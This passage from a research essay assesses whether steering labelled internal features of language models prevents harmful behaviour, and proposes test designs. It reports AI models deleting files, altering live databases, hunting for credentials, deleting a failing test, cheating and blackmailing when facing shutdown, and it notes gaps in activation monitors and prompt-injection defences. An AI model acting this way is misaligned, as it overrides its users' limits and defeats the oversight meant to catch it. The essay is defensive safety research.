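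The result for anger doesn't establish an interaction either. A single feature can have one effect at moderate strength and another at high strength while everything else stays the same. But the result does mean a developer can't assume that steering twice as hard will have twice the effect.

### Calm and destructive actions

Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards calm made it less likely to blackmail or cheat, but steering Mythos Preview towards similar emotions had a harmful effect. Anthropic studied cases in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview took drastic steps without its user's authorisation, such as deleting files or changing a live database. The researchers cut real transcripts off just before the destructive step and had the model continue them with and without steering.

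Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common. Steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less common, as did using persona vectors to steer towards traits such as caution and perfectionism. Anthropic's explanation is that positive emotions make the model more likely to act immediately, while negative ones make it more likely to reason first, which usually leads it to identify the risks.

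The same pattern appeared without steering. In the steps before a destructive action, representations of positive emotions were more active than in similar transcripts where the model stopped to think, and representations of negative emotions and traits related to rigour were less active.

This comes close to claim (b). The prompts were real, the emotions were ordinary features at their natural strengths, and steering showed that they could affect the outcome. But the researchers did not test whether the emotions had to occur in combination, and the labelled safety-relevant features were also often active during this kind of misbehaviour. The emotions seem to work largely by changing whether the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. That reasoning takes many tokens, so much of the effect builds up over many passes through the network.

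Steering a model towards calm might reduce cheating but increase destructive actions. The two results come from different models, so nobody has shown this trade-off in a single one. A developer who tested calm steering only on blackmail and cheating would miss any increase in destructive actions.

### Do the directions represent emotions?

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers another explanation for these results. The model may represent its situation, for instance that its options are running out or that someone is watching. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction built from emotional stories would partly capture them. The "desperate" direction would be an imperfect stand-in for whatever drives the behaviour.

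This would explain why "paranoid" and "perfectionist" have similar effects on destructive actions even though one is an emotion and the other a character trait, since both suggest a situation that calls for care. It might also explain how steering towards desperation could produce cheating without any sign of desperation in the text.

Peiris also cites a case in which Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. Activation of its "desperate" direction fell once it had settled on a trivial approach, and activation of "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented a wrong proof. This is weaker evidence, because people are also often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. Also, without an independent way to tell which situation the model represents, some description of its circumstances could explain almost any behaviour.

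The more useful criticism is that Anthropic did not report results from its two main tools together where comparing them would matter most. Peiris points out that the Mythos Preview card gives emotion readings but no SAE features for the cheating episodes, and SAE features but no emotion readings for episodes in which the model hid what it had done. If a feature for cheating became active before desperation rose, desperation would look more like a symptom than a cause. If no such feature was active at any point, the case for (b) would be stronger.

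### When a danger feature prevents danger

Even a feature with an obviously relevant label can be hard to use. In one Mythos Preview transcript, the model went looking for login credentials it hadn't been given. Anthropic steered a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in both directions, and both reduced the behaviour. Turning the feature down led the model to work on the task by ordinary means, without considering the search. When the feature was turned up, the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue.

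In some other settings, turning up such a feature moderately made the misbehaviour more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the idea of the risky action and disapproval of it, so weak activation makes the idea more available and strong activation triggers a refusal. The ten emotion directions closest to the feature were all negative and intense, including "disgusted" and "enraged", though the overlap was small (the highest cosine similarity was 0.13).

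If this explanation is right, suppressing the feature could remove a signal that triggers refusal as well as one that promotes the risky behaviour. Researchers could test this by turning the feature up while preventing refusal features from responding. The model should then show more of the risky behaviour instead of refusing.

A feature's effect can also change during training, so a developer would have to repeat any steering tests after training the model further. Anthropic tried to explain why some kinds of misbehaviour became more common during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The effects of individual features often changed during this stage, so the researchers couldn't attribute the new behaviour simply to features becoming more or less active. In some cases they had more success searching the training data for examples that had rewarded similar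 behaviour.

### Failures that an alarm can miss

Anthropic also used SAE features to flag transcripts for review while training Mythos Preview. It chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), and flagged a transcript if one of them reached a level in the top 1% of a comparison set. A system based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying ones.

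Monitoring labelled features revealed real problems, including a case in which a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files on how its task would be scored. But this monitoring can't detect failures in which the labelled features are inactive, so the number of cases it catches can't show how rare those failures are.

Cases that researchers chose because of how the model behaved are more informative. In its study of overly aggressive actions, Anthropic often found active features indicating that an action was unsafe or against the rules. It similarly reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals and is aware at the time that they are transgressive. These findings count against the idea that serious failures usually bypass safety-relevant features. However, "often" allows for exceptions,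 and an active feature might register the misbehaviour without helping to cause it.

One case suggests that a failure can seem to involve no relevant feature because the SAE dictionary is missing it. Mythos Preview had to make some failing software tests pass, and it deleted another test that its changes had broken. Anthropic examined the activations with an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. On about 10% of the tokens, the descriptions mentioned how someone might grade the work, but the model's own text never did. The researchers found no matching SAE feature and suspect their dictionary was too small to include one.

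Someone relying on the SAE would have concluded that the model did not represent the grader at all. A missing feature can therefore look like evidence for (b). The verbaliser sometimes makes up details, but Anthropic trusted it here because the same theme kept recurring. Nobody tested whether this awareness of grading affected the model's behaviour.

### The incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, agents under test reached systems outside their test environments. The episodes in the Mythos Preview card come from that model's training and from use inside Anthropic, so they don't explain those incidents. The finding that Mythos 5 is aware of its transgressions is also too general to show what caused any particular incident.

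It is hard to tell from an agent's actions which features caused them. An agent might exceed its limits while features for concealment are strongly active, or because features for persisting after failure outweigh its caution, or because a feature that should have triggered a refusal never became active. To tell these apart, a developer would have to examine the activations from the incident and then test whether changing the suspected features prevents the same behaviour.

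### What outsiders can check

Anthropic chose which episodes and steering results to publish, and it found the features with its own SAEs. Outsiders can't steer these models, look for features the SAEs missed, or find out how many other experiments gave no clear result. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic says it chose steering strengths ad hoc to get the largest effects it could without making the model incoherent. Much of the Mythos Preview work used early versions of the model, and Anthropic believes the final version takes destructive actions less often and less severely.

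Developers have an interest in making their models look safe, but their reports aren't always flattering. Anthropic published test-awareness experiments that made the good behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5 look less impressive. The bigger problem is that nobody outside the company can tell whether the published cases are typical. OpenAI also found a single feature with a large effect, the toxic-persona feature in GPT-4o, but outsiders can't repeat that experiment on GPT-4o either.

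Researchers can try similar experiments on models they control. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently during evaluations to study the effect that Anthropic found. Because the researchers create the difference themselves, they know what a successful steering method should reveal, which Anthropic could not know for Sonnet 4.5. However, a deliberately trained behaviour may be simpler inside the model than one that developed on its own.

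*Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State* tested the role of desperation in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. On a single prompt in which it faced shutdown, the model chose blackmail about two thirds of the time. A direction inside the model predicted which choice it would make, but steering along that direction with standard methods did little to change the choice. Steering along a direction from calm to desperate could make blackmail more or less frequent. In this one scenario, steering an ordinary emotion was more effective than steering the direction that best matched the harmful decision.

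## How to test whether single-feature steering is enough

Steering labelled features is enough for a given kind of harm if it prevents nearly all the failures that matter, including ones nobody had seen when choosing the features, and causes few new ones. Most experiments so far have measured averages, and others have examined a few hand-picked failures. Ding and colleagues came closer to testing this by evaluating REINS on held-out requests, but it is unclear whether any labelled feature was active in the remaining failures.

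### A study of held-out failures

A study of one model and one kind of harm, such as help with fraud, could run as follows:

1. A safety team chooses the labelled features, the layers and the steering strengths, and writes them down.
2. A separate team, which has not seen the list, collects failures, meaning real prompts to which the unsteered model gives a harmful answer.
3. Researchers record how active each labelled feature was up to the harmful content, and compare this with harmless answers on similar subjects.
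4. They run each prompt again many times with no steering, with the labelled features steered, with random directions of equal size, and with groups of ordinary features that match the labelled ones in number, layer and typical activity.
5. A judge who doesn't know which condition produced an answer scores it for harm and coherence.
6. They repeat steps 4 and 5 on prompts that the unsteered model handled safely, to find any failures that steering causes.

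The teams have to be separate because features tend to look better on the failures used to choose them. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, saw this while developing a steering defence against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI agent retrieves, such as an email. On the development data, a new version of the defence let through 6.3% of one type of attack, half the existing version's rate. On held-out test data, the new version let through 4 of 24 attacks and the existing one let through 1, so he rejected the new version.

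Step 3 needs a careful definition of "active". Suppose a feature counts as active when its reading is in the top 1%. With 50 labelled features and an answer of 500 tokens, each layer has 25,000 readings, and about 250 will pass that threshold by chance. Researchers could instead set the thresholds so that only 5% of harmless answers activate any labelled feature. The labelled features would then count as at baseline if none crosses its threshold.

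The condition without steering is necessary because a failure that happened once may not happen again. If a prompt produces harmful output 30% of the time, doing nothing will seem to fix the failure in 70% of runs. Russinovich found that the success rate of the same attacks on one undefended model varied between 43% and 49%, even with settings meant to make the output repeatable.

Each failure then belongs to one of four groups:

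| | Steering helps | Steering does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled features active | Steering works as intended | The features detect the harm without controlling it, or backup features replace them |
| Labelled features at baseline | Steering works by another route, such as adding refusal | Neither monitoring nor steering these features would have caught the failure |

Steering helps if it reduces harmful answers more than the random directions do, without producing more broken text. The key quantity is $q$, the share of all failures in the bottom right group.

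Recording a feature's activity doesn't show whether steering it will work. Russinovich found a direction for prohibition that separated attacks cleanly, but steering along it barely changed their success rate (29.9% against 30.3%). In the bottom row of the table, clamping the labelled features to zero can hardly help, because they are already inactive or close to it. Adding refusal might still help, so the study should report suppression and addition separately.

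### What the results would mean

If $q$ is near zero and the top right group is also small, the result would support claim (a), that steering the labelled features prevents the failures that matter. The test should weight failures by severity, because one answer that helps someone build a weapon matters more than a hundred that help with petty fraud.

A high value would count against (a) but would not establish (b), that natural interactions among ordinary features cause failures while the labelled ones stay inactive. The cause might be a single ordinary feature, or the harm might build up over many steps. CounterSteer has the second problem with attacks that leave the agent's task in place but change a detail, such as the address an email goes to. Russinovich found that activations on the injected text predicted little better than chance whether the model would obey. The decision could be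 read from activations only as the model wrote out the altered detail, often after it had quoted the instruction in its reasoning. With steering at that point, 4 of 65 attacks succeeded, compared with 5 of 65 without it.

The matched groups of ordinary features help narrow down the cause. If suppressing one of them prevents failures in the bottom right group, researchers can remove its features separately and together and compute the interaction. If the separate effects add up to the combined effect, the developer needs a longer list of features. If they don't, and the features were at natural strengths, the result supports (b).

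Step 6 tests claim (c), that steering causes new failures. Claims (a) and (c) can both be true, in which case the net effect depends on how many failures steering prevents and how many it causes. For example, if a model fails on 100 of a million prompts, steering might prevent 90 of those failures but cause new ones on 1 in 5,000 of the other prompts, or about 200. Steering along the random directions shows how many of the new failures come from pushing the activations at all, rather than from the particular features.

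### Ruling out a missing feature

The labelled features can stay at baseline because the dictionary lacks the relevant feature, as may have happened with Mythos Preview's awareness of grading. Researchers have to rule this out before they treat a high $q$ as evidence of interactions.

Researchers could start with the SAE's error term. If removing it stops the failure, but removing a random vector of the same size does not, the cause probably lies in something the SAE missed. They could also compute the difference in mean activations between the unexplained failures and similar harmless prompts, then test whether steering along that direction prevents held-out failures.

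A direction found in this way may be a sum of ordinary features rather than a missing feature. For example, if every failure involves both a country and a writing style, the difference in means will contain the sum of those two features. Researchers can check this by applying the interaction formula to the reading along the direction. An interaction of zero means the direction is just a sum, while a large one means the model has computed something specific to the combination.

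The layer at which the combination is represented also matters. Two features that jointly cause a harmful answer must eventually make harmful words more likely, so some late layer will almost certainly represent their combined effect. If a direction for the combination appears early enough to steer, the developer can add it to the list. A direction that appears only as the model is choosing the harmful word is of little use, and calling it a missing feature would stretch the term.

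### Random directions

Russinovich tested CounterSteer on five open models with 8 to 106 billion parameters. The defence subtracts a fixed direction at every token of the text an agent retrieves. It cut attack success rates from 21–100% to 0–17%, depending on the model and the type of attack.

To test whether the fitted direction mattered, he compared it with random directions of matched size on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In one set of 141 cases, attack success was 0.026 with the fitted direction and 0.191 with a matched random control, but the difference was not significant by the conventional standard ($p = 0.125$).

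The problem is the number of random directions. If the fitted direction were no better than the random ones, each would be equally likely to come out best. With $k$ random directions, the smallest possible $p$-value is therefore

$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

With seven draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, or 0.125, however well the fitted direction performs. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. More test cases would make each success rate more precise but would not lower this minimum.

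Random directions also differ widely in their effects. On the data used for fitting, attack success with matched random directions ranged from 0 to 0.477. Some stopped every attack, so a researcher who tested only one of those might conclude that the fitted direction was useless.

Matching size alone may not be enough, because a direction can make a model look safe by damaging it. One random direction disrupted ordinary work exactly as much as the fitted one but still let through 30 times as many attacks. This is good evidence that the fitted direction has a specific effect. Russinovich also checked that the defended model had not simply stopped acting.

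The same controls suggest that much of the drop in ordinary task performance was not specific to the fitted direction. In an early test, steering along it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed by 14.5 percentage points, while two random directions reduced it by 21.8 and 27.3. Steering less strongly might therefore preserve more of that performance than choosing a better direction.

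### How many failures to collect

Suppose researchers collect 300 failures and none belongs in the bottom right group. If the true share were 1%, the chance of this would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. More generally, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn}$$

which is 5% when $qn$ is about 3. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is therefore about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 cases it is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. If 15 of the 300 failures did belong in the group, the true share would probably be between 3% and 8%.

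The test cases have to be independent, and 300 rewordings of one jailbreak may count for little more than one case. Russinovich attacked 16 samples three times each, and none of the attacks succeeded. Treating these as 48 independent attempts would have put the upper bound on the success rate at about 6%. He counted only the 16 samples, which put the bound at about 21%, and did not claim that the defence was robust to this attack.

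The bound also covers only failures like those the team collected. People tend to look for failures they can imagine, and failures caused by strange combinations of ordinary features are easy to overlook. A low $q$ could therefore mean that such failures are rare or that nobody knew how to find them.

### Searching through combinations

Researchers could search for dangerous feature combinations before a failure occurs, but testing every pair is impractical. A dictionary of 34 million features contains roughly $6 \times 10^{14}$ pairs. Testing each pair once, with one prompt and one steering strength, would take about 18 years even at a million model runs per second.

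Starting from a real prompt makes the search much smaller. If 300 features are active on a token, they form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million sets of three. Using a real prompt also keeps the features at their natural strengths, but it leaves other prompts untested.

Software testers face a similar problem and use covering designs, which test many combinations in each run. This design covers every pair of three features:

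| Run | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four on-off combinations. The same idea covers every pair of 1,000 features in 14 runs. All the features are off in one run, and each feature is on in a different set of 7 of the other 13. Any two of these sets overlap, so both features are on together at least once. The sets are different but the same size, so each feature is also on at least once without the other. There are 1,716 possible sets, enough for all 1,000 features. For 34 million features, 29 runs would be enough.

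This saving in runs is mostly unavailable for language models, because the designs turn on too many features at once. After the first run, the design for 1,000 features turns on about 540 at a time, and the design for 34 million turns on about 18 million, while a typical token has fewer than 300 active. This would put the model in a state that no prompt could produce, and it would probably write gibberish. If it gave a harmful answer, any of about half the features in the dictionary could be responsible. If each run may turn on only 300 features, it covers at most 44,850 pairs, so covering every pair among 34 million features takes at least 13 billion runs.

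Covering designs work for software because few failures need many conditions at once. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, one or two factors cause most software failures, and nearly all involve at most six. In one example, a fault occurs only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. NIST's *Our Research Program* gives the same maximum of six for thousands of failure reports. The guide adds that covering all these combinations does not guarantee finding every defect.

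We don't know whether this pattern holds inside a neural network. Programmers write conditions with a few terms, while a network adds up hundreds of influences. Features also vary in strength, so testing them only as on or off may not be enough. NIST says the number of tests grows logarithmically with the number of factors but exponentially with the number of factors in each combination. With ten strengths per feature, a single set of six features has a million settings.

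### Looking for a few large interactions

Sparse interaction search avoids listing every combination by assuming that only a few matter. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) applied it in *SPEX* to the words, sentences or image patches in a model's input. In a film review that says an actor "never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores. SPEX identifies the two words as an interacting pair.

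SPEX masks different sets of inputs and records how the output changes. It writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible set of inputs. Each term's sign depends on whether the mask keeps an odd or even number of the inputs in that term's set. There are $2^{1000}$ terms for 1,000 inputs, but if only a few are large, well-chosen masks will place most of those in separate bins. Shifting the masks then flips the sign of each large term in a pattern that identifies the inputs in its set, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal.

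With the published settings, SPEX takes about 38,000 runs for 1,000 inputs, which have about 8 trillion combinations of up to five. On long inputs, it reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score inputs separately. *ProxySPEX* (2025) presents a successor meant to need fewer runs. It also notes that an earlier framework for scoring interactions could not handle more than about 20 inputs.

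Researchers could apply the same search to SAE features by removing sets of them, as Ma and colleagues did with 16 features. For 300 active features, the search would take about 32,000 runs per prompt. That is not many fewer than the 44,850 needed to test every pair, but far fewer than the 20 billion needed to test every set of five.

The search works worst when a failure needs many features. If an output jumps by $J$ only when $t$ particular features are all present, the jump is split equally among $2^t$ terms, each of size $J/2^t$. In the earlier example, the rare jump of 4 needed five features, so each of its terms is 0.125, while the terms for ordinary separate effects are 0.5. If the jump needed ten features, each term would be about 0.004, and a search for large terms would probably discard them as noise.

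Kang, Butler and colleagues found that the important interactions usually involved fewer than five inputs. This is encouraging, but the inputs were words in a prompt, and the result may not hold for features inside a model. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that failures come from huge numbers of weak interactions, the assumption behind the search is wrong for the failures that matter most.

### Flagging unusual mechanisms

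Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output if the model seems to have produced it in an unusual way, even if the output looks normal. It doesn't require a list of harmful features.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start with a small set of trusted examples on which the model is known to behave normally. They make many slight changes to the model's weights and record the loss each time, which is high when the model finds an answer unlikely. If two answers depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. By default, the score for a new input $x$ is the average correlation with the $n$ trusted examples:

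$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{corr}(\ell_i, \ell_x)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the series of losses on trusted example $i$, and $\ell_x$ is the series for the model's own answer to $x$. A low score means the trusted examples explain little about the answer.

The main tests used backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. On a benchmark for image models, the method averaged 0.93 on a measure of defence effectiveness across seven attacks and four datasets, against 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it scored at least 0.98 on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored case as more suspicious than a random normal one. It also worked on models whose backdoors evaded detectors that read activations. SAE monitoring reads activations too, so a detector based on weights could catch failures that SAE monitoring misses.

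Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 2% of normal outputs. If 1 output in 10,000 is anomalous, a million outputs produce 90 correct alarms and about 20,000 false ones.

The method might also miss interactions among ordinary features. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to avoid disturbing normal behaviour, so it relies on changes to the weights that hardly affect normal answers. A harmful combination of ordinary features might instead use the same weights as many trusted examples, and so look normal. In Soares's story, for instance, the AI deceives its operators with a technique it had often used on harmless problems.

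In preliminary tests, the method also detected images unlike those the model had trained on, so it might flag a harmless request just because the request is unfamiliar. Applying the method to the failures in the bottom right group would show whether it catches failures that steering doesn't prevent.

### What a safety case would have to show

A developer that relies on steering must eventually argue that its model is safe enough to release. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early framework for such arguments. It defines a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting, and gives 0.1% over the deployment period as an example of an acceptable risk.

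One argument is that developers can read a model's internal computations and intervene when they detect dangerous reasoning. This argument was judged potentially strong in principle but weak to moderate in practicality. Developers have to show that no dangerous reasoning occurs anywhere in the model, and their tools may not be precise enough to find it all. A model might also reason about biological weapons indirectly, without triggering those tools. Sparse autoencoders have improved since 2024, but both objections still apply to any list of labelled features.

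If a model will receive a million dangerous requests and a single harmful answer could cause a catastrophe, keeping the total risk below 0.1% requires a failure rate below one in a billion per request. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about 3 billion independent tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and Clymer and colleagues warn that users may find jailbreaks that evaluators did not.

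A safety case would therefore need another reason to believe that untested combinations are harmless. The guarantees that Greenspan and colleagues hope to develop might provide one. A proven limit on the joint effect of everything outside the labelled features would come close to establishing premise 2 of the earlier argument. Without such a limit, the safety case would rest on incomplete understanding, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety guarantees with that basis may fail unexpectedly.

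Developers can test whether their methods find planted problems. Clymer and colleagues suggest training two models, one of which misbehaves on a narrow set of inputs, and asking developers to identify the misbehaving model using only inputs on which both behave well. To test for interactions, evaluators could train a model to misbehave only when two ordinary features occur together. If the developer's tools missed the planted pair, their failure to find natural pairs would be little evidence that none exist. Tools that found the planted pair might still miss natural ones, since a planted interaction may be unusually simple.

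The case would also have to hold against people who try to defeat the steering. Developers could fine-tune a model to evade their tools, as Clymer and colleagues propose, or give attackers full knowledge of the defence. Russinovich took the second approach, optimising attacks against the exact direction CounterSteer uses, and 2 of 52 succeeded. A simpler search that only varied the wording succeeded on 13 of 18 samples when the goal was to change a detail of the agent's task.

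In the 2024 framework, developers assess each part of a system separately and then ask whether the parts could cause a catastrophe together. An agent's plan could be spread over several copies of the model, so making each answer safe would not show whether the copies could cause a catastrophe together.

Clymer and colleagues also recommend that auditors keep checking a safety case after release and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. For steering, further training would be a reason to repeat the study. Clymer and colleagues also suggest reviewing the safety case alongside a "risk case", in which someone argues the opposite side. The team that collects failures in step 2 would be well placed to write the risk case, if the developer lets them look for failures after release and publish what they find.
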